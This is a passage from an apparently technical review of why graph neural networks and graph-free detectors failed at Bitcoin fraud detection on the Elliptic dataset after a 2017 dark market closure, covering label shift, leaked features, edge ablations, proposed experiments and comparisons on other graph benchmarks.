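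Maganti dates the changes to early 2019 and suggests that tighter controls at exchanges and the falling cryptocurrency prices of 2018 and 2019 contributed. The data end in October 2017, so events in those two years cannot have affected the transactions.

### Did only the class prior change?

The illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.6 per cent in training to 0.3 per cent at time step 46. If this had been a pure label shift, a graph-free detector would have kept its recall, and its F1 would have fallen only because its precision fell.

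We can estimate how far. Over the whole test period, Maganti's GraphSAGE caught 67 per cent of the illicit transactions, and its precision of 0.709 implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.9 per cent of the licit ones. In the last column below, we apply these two rates to the illicit share at each step. The rates include the months after the closure, when the detector performed badly, so the estimates are, if anything, too low for a detector that still worked as well as it had before.

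| Step | Approximate date (2017) | Illicit share | Reported F1 | F1 if only the prior had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | End of March | 13.6% | 0.784 | 0.75 |
| 38 | May | 14.7% | 0.510 | 0.75 |
| 42 | Start of July | 11.1% | 0.346 | 0.74 |
| 43 | Mid-July | 1.8% | 0.016 | 0.49 |
| 46 | August | 0.3% | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| 49 | 2 October | 11.8% | 0.027 | 0.74 |

The estimates for steps 43 and 46 may be too high for GraphSAGE, because a lower illicit share also changes the mix of neighbours it averages over. This effect cannot explain the result at step 49, where the illicit share was 11.8 per cent, almost exactly the training level. Under a pure label shift, the neighbourhoods and the F1 should have recovered there too, but the reported F1 was 0.027. A lower illicit share also cannot explain the start of the decline, since F1 more than halved between steps 35 and 42 while the share stayed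 close to its training level.

The random forest does not use the edges, so changes in neighbourhoods cannot affect it through them. Over the test period it caught about 72 per cent of illicit transactions and wrongly flagged about 0.2 per cent of licit ones. If these rates had held at every step, its F1 would have been about 0.79 at step 43 and still 0.61 at step 46. Maganti reports, however, that the forest also collapsed within a single step.

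GraphSAGE was still flagging transactions as fraud at step 49, although Maganti says that it stopped predicting fraud after the closure. Its recall of 0.040 and precision of 0.020 at that step together imply that it flagged nearly a quarter of the labelled transactions. Only 2 per cent of the flagged transactions were illicit, compared with an expected 11.8 per cent if it had flagged transactions at random. By then the network rated illicit transactions as less suspicious than licit ones.

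Maganti's per-step scores do not match the benchmark's overall recall of 0.67 for GraphSAGE. Maganti gives recall at six of the steps, and averages of 0.542 over steps 35 to 42 and 0.087 afterwards. Even if recall at the other steps were as high as these figures allow, recall over the whole period would be about 0.54 on Maganti's counts. The per-step scores must therefore come from a different training run. The counts also add up to 14,650 labelled transactions instead of 16,670. So the size of the collapse at any single step is uncertain, but the collapse is not in doubt, because Weber and colleagues saw it in 2019 in every method they tested.

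They also retrained the forest after every test step, assuming that investigators had learned the true labels by then, but it still could not reliably find the new illicit transactions. If these had resembled the earlier ones, the forest should have recognised them even without retraining. A new kind of fraud would explain the failure, because the forest had very few examples of it to learn from. On Maganti's counts, steps 43 to 48 supplied only about 3 per cent of the illicit examples available before step 49.

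The illicit class had probably changed, perhaps because the trade moved elsewhere. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), a study of Bitcoin payments involving dark markets, found that closures mainly affected less active users and that highly active ones moved quickly to another market. The illicit share could then recover while the payments came from different sites with different payment patterns. The mix of crimes may have changed too, since the label also covers scams, ransomware and Ponzi schemes. The public data can't settle this because they don't identify the entities, and a change in which entities Elliptic had labelled would look much the same.

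### Why the drift measure stayed flat

Maganti's main evidence for label shift is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of feature drift. It compares two sets of feature vectors using the average similarity between their members, and it is zero when both sets have the same distribution. The discrepancy between the training data and each test step ranged from 0.20 to 0.31, with no jump at step 43. Maganti concludes that the features of each class stayed about the same.

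The conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure pools both classes, each in proportion to its share. At step 43, more than 98 per cent of the labelled transactions were licit. If the similarity between two transactions runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does, replacing every illicit transaction at that step with something entirely different would move the measure by at most about 0.03. The measure already varied by up to 0.11 between steps. At step 49 the illicit share was large enough for an extreme change to show, but a moderate one would still be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

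A change in the illicit class alone would make the detectors fail while leaving the drift measure flat, as happened here. Comparing illicit transactions from before and after the closure would test this directly.

### Was the threshold to blame?

Another explanation is that the detectors kept their predictive skill and only their cut-off was out of date. In *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, Bhatt and Sharma (2026) trained a logistic regression on the Elliptic data and chose the threshold that minimised the weighted error on past transactions, counting a missed illicit transaction as 10 or 25 times as bad as a false alarm. In one design, they retrained the model for each time step on the ten steps before it. The old threshold's weighted error was often about twice that of the best threshold in hindsight, or more, and they attribute this more to the outdated decision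 rule than to any loss of predictive accuracy.

This is a fair warning about fixed thresholds, but comparing them with the best threshold in hindsight can mislead when a detector no longer works well, because the best threshold may then flag nothing. Suppose a missed illicit transaction costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. Maganti counts 18 illicit transactions at step 43. Flagging nothing costs 180, while flagging 110 transactions and catching one illicit one costs 170 + 109 = 279. The threshold chosen in hindsight would cut the cost by about a third without catching any illicit transactions.

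Going by Maganti's own figures, GraphSAGE's ranking of transactions seems to have failed after the closure, not just its cut-off. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 0.483 over steps 35 to 42 to 0.031 over steps 43 to 49. A random ranking would score about 0.03 to 0.04 in the later steps, where 3 to 4 per cent of transactions were illicit. The best possible threshold for those steps gave an F1 of 0.068, about the same as flagging every transaction (0.06 to 0.07). Maganti nevertheless describes the collapse as a threshold problem.

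One later result looks better, but the score may depend on a step from before the closure. Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026), in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, trained a forest on steps up to 34 and tested it from step 42 onwards. It reached an average precision of 0.54, as Liang and colleagues report. Step 42 was the last one before the closure, and 11.1 per cent of its labelled transactions were illicit. A forest that ranked transactions well in that step and badly in the later ones could reach the same score.

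### Features that contain the future

All these experiments use Elliptic's features, some of which contain information from after the test period. Elliptic published the features without definitions and rescaled their values to protect its intellectual property. Šafář and colleagues matched the transactions to the public blockchain, computed candidate features, and compared the results with the published numbers. They worked out the definitions of 91 of the 94 local features and 60 of the 72 neighbour summaries, and their reconstructed values agreed exactly with Elliptic's.

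Only 21 of the local features describe the transaction itself. The others describe the Bitcoin addresses involved, such as the total each had received, how many payments it had made, and how long it had been active. Elliptic computed all the address features at a single moment, when the blockchain had reached block 575,059. At about 144 blocks a day, that is more than a year and a half after the last test transaction.

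The record of a payment from June 2016 includes what its addresses did afterwards, up to 2019, which is information a detector in real use could not have. The reconstruction shows that Bhatt and Sharma are wrong to state that every feature uses only what was known at the time of the transaction.

The features also link the training and test periods. Elliptic computed each address's totals once, so an address that appears in both periods has the same totals in both. A payment's label depends on who controls the paying addresses, so two payments from one address usually have the same label. A detector can therefore score well in the test period by recognising addresses from training, without learning what illicit payments look like in general.

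This gives another possible reason for the collapse. If the detectors partly relied on recognising the closed market's addresses, they would have lost that advantage when those addresses became inactive after the closure. Šafář and colleagues did not test this, and they don't report how much the leaks raise any detector's score. The dataset's licence prevents them from publishing a corrected version, so they released a tool for building one. Any corrected data would keep the same labels, and they advise using these only for training and collecting a separate test set with no addresses in common.

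The rescaling causes a smaller leak, because Elliptic used each feature's average and spread over all 49 steps. Maganti checked a related step, a second rescaling in the new experiments, and found that fitting it to the training period alone changed the forest's F1 by 0.003. A forest is a poor test of this leak because decision trees split on the order of the values, which rescaling doesn't change. A neural network could be more sensitive.

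Elliptic computed the neighbour summaries from all of a transaction's neighbours on the blockchain, including those it left out of the released graph. The summaries therefore gave the forest information about neighbours that the graph networks could not reach through the edges. This information and the features from the future may each partly explain the forest's lead, but the neural networks received both in their inputs too.

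### The same addresses, split by date

Liang and colleagues measured how much a careless split can add to a score on the Elliptic++ dataset. *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (Elmougy and Liu, 2023) introduced this extension of Elliptic, built from the same transactions. It describes more than 822,000 Bitcoin addresses with 55 features each, and the task is to classify addresses instead of transactions. Elmougy and Liu split the labelled addresses 70 to 30 by their position in the file, so both parts contained addresses from the same months. Their random forest had an F1 of 0.845 on the illicit class.

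Liang and colleagues first reproduced this score, getting 0.846. They then trained on the addresses that first appeared in steps 1 to 34 and tested on those that first appeared later. Finally, they recomputed the features of each training address from its transactions up to the end of the training period.

| Split and features | Random forest F1 | Logistic regression F1 |
|---|---|---|
| By position, original features | 0.846 | 0.110 |
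| By date, original features | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| By date, features without future information | 0.291 | 0.285 |

Almost all of the forest's loss came from the split. Removing the future information changed the features of only 1.45 per cent of the training addresses, since most addresses are active only briefly, and the forest's small gain in the last row is about as large as the variation between runs. The leak in the original transaction features is much broader, affecting the address totals of nearly every transaction, and the transaction data was split by date from the start. The fall from 0.846 to 0.291 therefore can't be used to estimate what the 0.821 on the transaction data would become without leaks.

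Illicit addresses made up 5.4 per cent of the training set and 5.3 per cent of the test set, so a change in their share does not explain why a graph-free detector lost most of its skill. The later addresses differed from the earlier ones in some other way. Liang and colleagues give one score for the whole test period, so part of the loss may have come before the dark market closed.

Some of it may also be an artefact of the features, which include the block numbers of an address's first and last transactions. These are effectively dates. With the split by position, a forest can use them to work out which months an address belongs to and how common fraud was then. With the split by date, every test address has a later first block than any training address, and a decision tree can only treat it like the latest training addresses. Liang and colleagues kept all 55 features to keep their results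 comparable with the original study, and they did not report scores without the dates.

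## How much of the Bitcoin failure came from message passing?

Maganti blames much of the graph networks' collapse on message passing. Illicit transactions often have licit counterparties, such as exchanges and payment services. Maganti argues that averaging over these counterparties did little harm while 11.6 per cent of transactions were illicit. When the share fell to 0.3 per cent, the few remaining illicit transactions were each surrounded by licit ones, and two rounds of averaging moved their representations into the licit region. A perceptron does no averaging, so it should avoid this problem.

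The block model shows that a falling class prior can have this effect. If a falling prior explains the Bitcoin case, real edges should have helped before the dark market closed at step 43 and hurt afterwards. The harm should also have faded by step 49, when the illicit share was back at 11.8 per cent.

### Models without message passing failed too

*Label-GCN* (Bellei, Alattas and Kaaniche, 2021) trained several detectors on steps 1 to 34 and scored them separately on the steps from the closure onwards. The table gives F1 for the illicit class. The network in the last row also receives the true labels of each transaction's neighbours.

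| Detector | Steps 35–49 | Steps 43–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.811 | 0.030 |
| Logistic regression | 0.408 | 0.050 |
| Graph convolution | 0.564 | 0.015 |
| Graph convolution with neighbours' true labels | 0.755 | 0.364 |

After the closure, the graph convolutional network scored 1.5 points below the forest and 3.5 points below logistic regression. All three scored lower than a detector that flags every transaction, which would score about 0.07 given the share of illicit transactions Maganti reports for those steps. Removing message passing would therefore not have prevented the failure.

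Message passing may still have done harm. When every score is close to zero, the scores can't show whether averaging would have made the graph network fail even without whatever other change made the forest fail.

The forest uses 72 neighbour summaries, so a change in the neighbours could have affected it too. In Maganti's forest, these summaries account for 17.6 per cent of feature importance, a measure of how much each input contributes to the trees' decisions.

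### Real, shuffled and missing edges

Maganti tested the effect of the edges by training GraphSAGE ten times each with the real edges, with the same number of edges between random transactions, and with no edges. F1 was highest with the random edges and lowest with the real ones.

The table also includes the two versions of GraphSAGE from a separate comparison of training protocols. AUC is the probability that the network rates a random illicit transaction as more suspicious than a random licit one. The last column follows from precision, recall and the 6.5 per cent illicit share in the test period.

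| Edges and training | F1 | Precision | Recall | AUC | Licit transactions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, real edges | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.756 | 0.847 | 24% |
| Ablation, shuffled edges | 0.380 | 0.254 | 0.754 | 0.886 | 15% |
| Ablation, no edges | 0.316 | 0.196 | 0.811 | 0.876 | 23% |
| Protocol comparison, transductive | 0.294 | 0.182 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 24% |
| Protocol comparison, inductive | 0.689 | 0.709 | 0.670 | 0.928 | 2% |

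Maganti concludes that the real transaction graph is harmful because it surrounds illicit transactions with licit ones, while random neighbours add only harmless noise. But random neighbours are even more likely to be licit. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that about 23 per cent of an illicit Bitcoin transaction's neighbours are illicit, whereas with random neighbours the figure would be close to the illicit share of the labelled transactions, about 10 per cent. On this explanation, shuffling the edges should therefore have pulled illicit transactions further toward the licit ones and lowered recall. Recall was the same with real and shuffled edges, and the whole difference in F1 came from false alarms.

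The difference also appeared too early to explain the collapse. Maganti reports that shuffled edges beat real ones at every step of the stable period before the closure, and that all three versions collapsed after step 42, including the one with no edges, which had no neighbours to average over.

Another part of Maganti's account fits the ablation better. With real edges, the network may learn patterns of connection from the training period that don't hold later. Shuffled edges have no such patterns, so GraphSAGE can learn to give the neighbours' half of its input little weight. This explanation doesn't account for why shuffled edges also beat no edges by 6 points. Maganti suggests the random neighbours act like dropout, a training technique that adds noise to keep a network from memorising its data.

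The shuffling may also have added edges between time steps, which the real graph does not have. If Maganti drew the new endpoints from the whole graph, about a third of a training transaction's neighbours would come from the test period, and about two thirds of a test transaction's neighbours would come from the training period. In a related experiment, Maganti linked each transaction to the three with the most similar features in the next time step. This raised F1 from 0.290 to 0.549, so edges between periods may help in this set-up for reasons unrelated to the real payments.

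### Which protocol did the ablation use?

The ablation probably used transductive training, although Maganti calls it inductive in one place and elsewhere says it came from an older procedure that trained on random batches of 512 transactions. Its F1 of 0.290 is close to the transductive score of 0.294, and the precision, recall and AUC are almost identical too. Inductive training gave GraphSAGE an F1 of 0.689, and the random batches gave it 0.697.

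Random batches would not have made a useful test anyway. A random set of 512 transactions contains on average only one or two of the graph's 234,355 edges, so a network trained this way would have almost no neighbours to average.

The version without edges had an F1 of 0.316, far below the 0.549 of Maganti's perceptron under inductive training, although neither model uses edges. The two differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the ablation's training procedure greatly reduced accuracy whether or not the network had a graph. A difference of a few points between versions impaired in this way is weak evidence of how the same edges would affect a properly trained network.

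### A penalty blamed on edges that do not exist

To compare protocols, Maganti held the architecture, loss, training settings and random seeds fixed and changed only the graph available in training. The transductive version used all 203,769 transactions, while the inductive version used the 136,265 from the first 34 steps and the edges between them. Inductive training was 39.5 points better over ten matched pairs of runs.

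Transductive training lowered the score on the test transactions, even though it gives a network more information. Maganti attributes the drop to edges between training and test transactions, which mixed features from the later period into the training representations. Liang and colleagues likewise conclude that leaking the test period's graph structure hurts the network.

But the graph has no edges between time steps, as Maganti also notes. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) reports that the 49 steps are separate pieces of between 1,089 and 7,880 transactions. A training transaction therefore has the same neighbours, and the same neighbours' neighbours, in both protocols, so message passing can't have brought in anything from the test period.

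In Maganti's network, batch normalisation follows each of GraphSAGE's three message-passing layers and is the only operation that mixes transactions from different time steps. In transductive training, a third of the transactions it averages over come from the test period. Batch normalisation is therefore a likelier cause than message passing. It would affect a network without edges in the same way, and the ablation's low scores suggest that it did.

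It would still be surprising if batch normalisation accounted for the whole gap, because it shifts and rescales each feature by the same amounts for every transaction, and the next layer's weights can largely undo that. An unreported difference between the two sets of runs could have had the same result. Maganti could check this by computing the averages from the training transactions alone and changing nothing else.

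The 40-point penalty is also hard to reconcile with Maganti's criticism of earlier work, which attributes the higher scores of four published graph networks to leakage from transductive training. If exposure to the test period usually lowered scores that much, it could not also have inflated those results. Transductive training does not always do this kind of damage. Bellei and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network on the full graph, tested it on transactions drawn at random from all periods, and got an F1 of 0.79. Their network had no batch normalisation, but their test was also much easier because the training and test transactions came from the same months.

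### Adding the graph to a forest

The cleanest test of the edges in Maganti's paper uses two matched networks and inductive training. One is GraphSAGE. The other has the same size and settings, but Maganti removed its edges at every pass, so it does no averaging. Each network turns a transaction into a list of 256 numbers, which then serve as input to a random forest, either alone or next to the 165 original features. (Maganti leaves out one of the 166, the time step.)

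| Input to the forest | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original features only | 0.823 |
| Original features and GraphSAGE's numbers | 0.699 |
| Original features and the edge-free network's numbers | 0.680 |
| GraphSAGE's numbers only | 0.684 |
| Edge-free network's numbers only | 0.649 |

Message passing adds 3.5 points with the learned numbers alone and about 2 alongside the original features. So the real edges help a little under inductive training, whereas they hurt a little in the ablation. Both differences are larger than the variation between training runs, but all the runs share one set of test transactions, so the p-values of 0.0005 and 0.015 account for randomness in training and not for the peculiarities of this test period.

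Adding GraphSAGE's embeddings to the original features lowers the forest's F1 by 12.4 points, which Maganti counts against graph embeddings. But adding the edge-free network's embeddings lowers it by 14.2 points, so the loss comes from giving the forest a large set of learned inputs, not from message passing.

There are two likely reasons, and neither involves the graph. Maganti suggests the first, which is that each split in a tree considers a random selection of only about 20 of the 421 inputs, and on average only 8 of these are original features. The second is that the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, with a training F1 of 0.97 to 0.99. The features they produce nearly reveal the training labels, so the forest learns to depend on them, but they are much less reliable on later transactions.

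Earlier versions of the experiment also fit the first reason. Weber and colleagues added 100 numbers from a graph convolutional network to their forest's inputs, and F1 rose slightly, from 0.788 to 0.796. When they used only the local features, which leave out the neighbour summaries, F1 rose from 0.694 to 0.759. Bellei and colleagues did the same with all the features, and F1 fell from 0.811 to 0.787. In both studies the trees considered 50 inputs at each split, of which about 31 would have been original features, so the new numbers crowded out far fewer of the original ones.

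The gain of 6.5 points on the local features suggests that a transaction's neighbours carry useful information, but that the hand-made summaries already supply most of it. That leaves little for message passing to add, so the 2 points in Maganti's test are a poor measure of how useful the graph is. All these scores also cover the whole test period. By Maganti's counts, about three quarters of the illicit test transactions come from before the closure, so the scores mostly reflect the months when the detectors still worked.

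### The gap at each step

Maganti also plots the difference in F1 between GraphSAGE and the perceptron at each time step. GraphSAGE matches or beats the perceptron from step 35 to 42, then does worse at every step after the closure. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the change coincides with the closure.

This comparison is weak because the two models differ in more than their edges. GraphSAGE has 438,787 parameters and the perceptron has 61,187. A network seven times as large may fit the training period more closely and lose more performance afterwards, with or without edges. The edge-free network from the forest experiment would be a better comparison, but Maganti does not report its scores by step.

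The gap after the closure is also a difference between two very small numbers. Maganti describes the perceptron's decline as a small loss of discrimination, but also reports that every model, including the perceptron, collapsed almost completely after step 42. Step 46 has only three illicit transactions, so catching one more or one fewer can change F1 by half. Maganti also used test-period F1 to decide when to stop training. Most illicit test transactions predate the closure, so this selected the versions that did well before it, and each network's behaviour afterwards partly reflects that selection.

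The timing fits less well at the end of the data, where GraphSAGE still trailed the perceptron at step 49, so the rarity of illicit transactions can't be the only cause. Either the remaining illicit transactions had started to connect differently, or their features or their neighbours' features had changed.

### Did illicit transactions lose their illicit neighbours?

Maganti's explanation depends on the claim that, after the closure, the neighbours of illicit transactions were nearly all licit. Counting the labels of those neighbours at each time step would test this, but Maganti does not report such a count. Bellei and colleagues come closest by averaging the labels of each transaction's neighbours. They found that the averages differ between licit and illicit transactions, but they pooled all 49 time steps.

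The way Bitcoin handles change could keep the neighbours the same when illicit transactions become rare. A Bitcoin payment has to spend whole amounts received earlier, so the payer usually sends the change back to an address of their own. The next payment from that address belongs to the same person, and long chains of transactions from a single source build up. Elliptic's labels follow the source, so neighbours along a chain share a label. The length of a chain doesn't depend on how many other criminals are active, so these chains can offset a fall in the class prior.

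Two experiments with true labels suggest that at least some of these chains survived. In the last row of the first table, Bellei and colleagues gave the graph convolutional network the labels of each transaction's neighbours, but not the transaction's own label. Its F1 after the closure rose from 0.015 to 0.364. That score requires a recall of at least 22 per cent, so the labels helped the network find a fair number of illicit transactions. The labels would have helped much less if almost every transaction, licit or illicit, had only licit neighbours.

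Oliveira, Torres and colleagues (2021), in *GuiltyWalker*, took random walks backwards along payments from each transaction, stopping if they reached one known to be illicit. They added the lengths of these walks and the share that succeeded to a random forest's inputs. F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.85 over the whole test period, and by an average of 16 points from step 43 onwards. Of the 50 illicit transactions that the improved forest caught and the original missed, 48 had a path back to a known illicit transaction. Some of those paths may be long, and licit transactions can have them too, so this is weaker evidence about immediate neighbours.

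Neither method would work as a detector. No edges join the time steps, so both methods use only labels from the same three-hour snapshot as the transaction being classified, and investigators would not have those labels yet. But the labels do show how the later transactions were connected.

The gains were uneven. Oliveira and colleagues' forest still did poorly at steps 48 and 49. By Maganti's counts, those two steps contain about three quarters of the illicit transactions from after the closure. The recall needed for Bellei and colleagues' score could have come entirely from steps 43 to 47. So the illicit transactions may have kept their illicit neighbours while they were rare and lost them when they became common again, which is the opposite of the order Maganti's explanation predicts.

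### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Averaging may well have done some harm after the closure. The theory allows for it, and the gap between GraphSAGE and the perceptron has roughly the right timing. But none of these experiments changes only the edges, trains every version inductively and reports the results by step. An experiment that did would start with one GraphSAGE architecture in three versions:

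- with the real edges
- with edges shuffled inside each time step, so that every transaction keeps its number of neighbours and no edge joins two periods
- with no edges

All three should train on the same early steps, and the last few steps before step 35 should be used to decide when to stop training. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* sets aside steps 35 to 41 for such choices and tests from step 42. This keeps the test data out of those choices, but it leaves almost no steps for measuring how the edges performed before the closure.

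The inputs would have to exclude the 72 neighbour summaries, because these give the edge-free version information about the neighbours, and the address totals that include later activity. The tool that Šafář and colleagues released can compute those totals as they stood at each transaction's block. It can also collect every neighbour within a chosen number of steps, which the released graph does not, so the averages would cover the counterparties that an investigator could see. Batch normalisation should use averages from the training transactions only, or be left out.

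Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate would be easier to compare between time steps than F1, which changes with the share of illicit transactions. If averaging over licit neighbours caused the failure, the version with real edges should have higher recall than the edge-free version at first, then lower recall after step 43. If the illicit transactions themselves changed, recall should fall together in all three versions.

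A second stage could separate these two causes more directly, with the trained network's weights frozen. The researchers would take illicit transactions from before the closure, which the network can recognise, and replace their surroundings in the graph with those of illicit transactions from after it. They would then give the later transactions the surroundings of the earlier ones. The table gives the recall expected under each explanation.

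| Transaction's own features | Surrounding graph | If changed neighbours caused the failure | If the illicit transactions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before closure | Before closure | High | High |
| Before closure | After closure | Low | High |
| After closure | Before closure | High | Low |
| After closure | After closure | Low | Low |

A mixture of causes would give intermediate values, and the second row would measure how much damage the neighbours do on their own. The procedure needs the true labels of the transactions it moves, so it can help diagnose the failure but can't be used to detect fraud.

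The closure left few illicit transactions to study, only 39 in steps 43 to 46 on Maganti's counts. With an average of 2.3 neighbours each, about 23 per cent of them labelled, these transactions would have only about 20 labelled neighbours in total. That is too few to measure the mix of neighbours at each step with any precision, so a firm answer would probably need more labels for the same months or a different dataset.

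## Do graph networks do worse than graph-free models after a shift on other data?

Graph networks usually do no worse than graph-free models after a shift, on the data where researchers have compared the two carefully. They tend to lose part of their lead when the test data come from a later period, but on most graphs they keep some of it. Graph-free models do better on some fraud data, though nobody has shown that a shift was the reason.

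To attribute a drop in performance after a shift to neighbourhood averaging, a study needs scores for both a graph network and a graph-free model, each on ordinary test data and on shifted data. Ideally, the two models differ only in their use of edges. Few studies report all four scores.

### Industrial graphs tested on later data

The GraphLand benchmark by Bazhenov comes closest to testing this. Ten of its 14 datasets can be split either randomly or by time, in both cases with half the nodes for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. In the split by time, the training nodes joined the network first and the test nodes last. A third setting uses the split by time with inductive training.

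The table compares a graph attention network with gradient-boosted trees that use only a node's own features, on the eight datasets where the trees finished within a day. "Later" means the inductive setting. The scores are accuracy for the first two rows, average precision for the next two and R² for the rest. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions explain, and it can be negative.

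| What the model predicts | Trees, random | Trees, later | Attention, random | Attention, later | Network's lead, random | Network's lead, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a shop's product | 47.3 | 32.1 | 79.2 | 59.3 | 32 | 27 |
| Region of a social media user | 5.1 | 4.1 | 46.7 | 13.4 | 42 | 9 |
| Banned crowd workers | 49.9 | 15.9 | 63.8 | 24.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Artists who post explicit work | 45.0 | 37.3 | 50.6 | 41.6 | 6 | 4 |
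| Price of a shop's product | 74.0 | 63.6 | 81.7 | 69.7 | 8 | 6 |
| Advert click rate of a device | 29.6 | 26.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 6 | 11 |
| Views of a video streamer | 13.4 | −9.6 | 76.1 | 61.4 | 63 | 71 |
| Views of an artist | 36.4 | 42.9 | 59.0 | 52.4 | 23 | 10 |

The network's lead shrank on six datasets and grew on two, but never disappeared. Plain averaging held up less well. The graph convolutional network's lead over the trees fell from 30 points to 3 on users' regions and from 6 to 1 on product prices.

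Hiding the later nodes during training had no effect on the trees, which never used the edges, but it lowered the scores of most of the graph networks. On product categories, for example, the graph convolutional network's score fell from 56.9 to 47.1. Maganti found the opposite on Bitcoin, where the inductive protocol gave far higher scores, which is another reason to suspect that something other than the edges caused that result.

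The split by time changes several things at once, and Bazhenov does not separate their effects. One is the class prior, which sets the average precision of a detector with no skill. It fell from 21.8 to 8.6 per cent for banned workers and from 10.0 to 7.8 per cent for explicit artists, so part of the drop in both models' scores on these tasks comes from these classes becoming rarer.

The class prior fell most, in relative terms, on a graph of almost three million websites, where the share of fraudulent sites dropped from 0.66 to 0.15 per cent. The graph convolutional network lost 78 per cent of its average precision there (15.6 to 3.4), while GraphSAGE lost 32 per cent (20.5 to 13.9). This would be expected if losing same-class neighbours caused the drop, because GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours'. But on the banned-workers data, with the later nodes visible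 in training, GraphSAGE scored only 17.1 and the graph convolutional network 46.7. The tree models did not finish on the website graph, so it has no graph-free score for comparison.

Trees and neural networks differ in more than their use of edges, but the benchmark also includes a perceptron that shares its code with the graph networks and lacks only their message-passing step. All four graph networks beat this perceptron on all 14 datasets in a random split with few labels, and Bazhenov reports that the edges helped just as clearly in the splits by time.

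The trees improved on all eight later test sets when they also received the mean, maximum and minimum of the neighbours' features. With these features they scored 45.5 on banned workers, while the four graph networks averaged between 22.9 and 32.4. The networks' scores varied by 8 to 10 points between training runs. The neighbours' features were still informative on the later data, but the networks had trouble learning a stable way to use them.

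Bazhenov looked for datasets where the graph helps, so we can't use the benchmark to estimate how often graphs help in general. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that a helpful graph usually remains helpful when the nodes are newer.

### Fraud graphs where graph-free models win

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) were early to raise the opposite worry, in *Alleviating Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection*. They found that fraudulent users in a graph of Amazon reviewers had a same-label share of 0.113 in the training data and 0.043 in the test data, while the share for honest users hardly changed (0.979 and 0.976). They suggest that annotators cause some of this drop, since a fraudster surrounded by known fraudsters is easier to spot and so more likely to be labelled.

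The change removes most of the benefit of averaging, although it looks small. Averaging preserves 9.2 per cent of the centroid gap before the change and 1.9 per cent after it. Each user in this graph has several hundred neighbours, so even a narrow gap can be useful. In the earlier example with feature means of ±1, noise of 1 and 400 neighbours with independent noise, a cut-off midway between the training averages would catch 94 per cent of the fraudsters before the change and 19 per cent after it. A cut-off on the user's own feature would catch 84 per cent both times.

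To test their account, Gao and colleagues built splits in which a node's chance of entering the training set equalled its same-label share. Graph networks lost ranking ability under these splits, more on Amazon than on a graph of Yelp reviews. The only graph-free results come from the ordinary split, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.908 on Amazon, ahead of the graph convolutional network (0.867), graph attention (0.850) and GraphSAGE (0.754). It also beat all three on Yelp. The standard networks were therefore behind before any deliberate shift, and we don't know whether logistic regression would have lost less under the shift. Several networks designed for fraud beat logistic regression on both graphs, so the edges did contain useful information.

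The gap in favour of graph-free models is far larger in *A Multi-Scale Graph Learning Framework with Temporal Consistency Constraints* (Lei, Shen and Song, 2026). They turned PaySim, a set of simulated mobile-money payments, into weekly graphs whose nodes are accounts. An account counts as positive if it took part in a fraudulent payment that week. They trained on the first 70 per cent of the weeks, tuned on the next 15 per cent and tested on the rest. The last column of the table is calculated from their reported precision, recall and accuracy, which together determine the share of positives among the accounts tested.

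| Model | Uses edges | AUC | Average precision | Implied share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | No | 0.981 | 0.854 | 1.7% |
| Random forest | No | 0.892 | 0.760 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.956 | 0.753 | 1.6% |
| Graph attention | Yes | 0.853 | 0.112 | 0.2% |
| Graph convolution | Yes | 0.688 | 0.056 | 0.1% |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.609 | 0.045 | 0.1% |
| Their own graph model | Yes | 0.717 | 0.061 | 0.1% |
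| Their own model without the week's edges | No | 0.648 | 0.052 | 0.1% |

The numbers in the last column should all be the same. They differ, so either the two groups of models were tested on different accounts or some of the printed figures are wrong. Average precision depends on the share of positives, so the gap in average precision is not a fair measure. AUC doesn't depend on that share, and the perceptron is still well ahead on AUC.

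Even so, the edges don't seem to be why the graph models did worse. When Lei and colleagues removed the week's edges from their own model, it got worse and stayed far behind the perceptron. Most of the perceptron's advantage must therefore come from something else in how they built or trained the graph models. They also kept only 200,000 transactions to save computation, which removed many of the links an account would otherwise have. They ran no random split, so we can't tell from the figures how much drift over time contributed.

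The best graph and graph-free models performed about equally on their two other datasets. On car insurance claims, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.614, the best graph network 0.610 and the perceptron 0.559. On flood insurance records, every model scored between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. Neither dataset came with a graph, so the team built one for each by linking policies that shared a region or other characteristics.

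### Benchmarks that compare graph networks with each other

Much of the research on shifted graphs compares ways of training a graph network, rather than comparing graph networks with graph-free models. *GOOD* (2022) is a benchmark with five datasets for node-level tasks and six for tasks on whole graphs. For a chosen property of the data, it makes one split without a shift, one with a covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not, and one with a concept shift, where that relation changes. It compares ten training methods. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CGRL*, still describe it as a standard testbed.

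*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) splits nodes by how central they are, how close they are to a chosen node, or how densely their surroundings are connected. With ordinary training, average accuracy over eight datasets fell by 4.4 per cent for the centrality split, 13.6 per cent for closeness and 5.5 per cent for density. The drops varied a lot between graphs, and the closeness split lowered accuracy by 31 per cent on a graph of Amazon photo products but only 1 per cent on one of the two co-authorship graphs. These figures compare a graph network only with itself. A perceptron might have dropped as much or more on the same nodes, since distant parts of a graph can differ in their features too.

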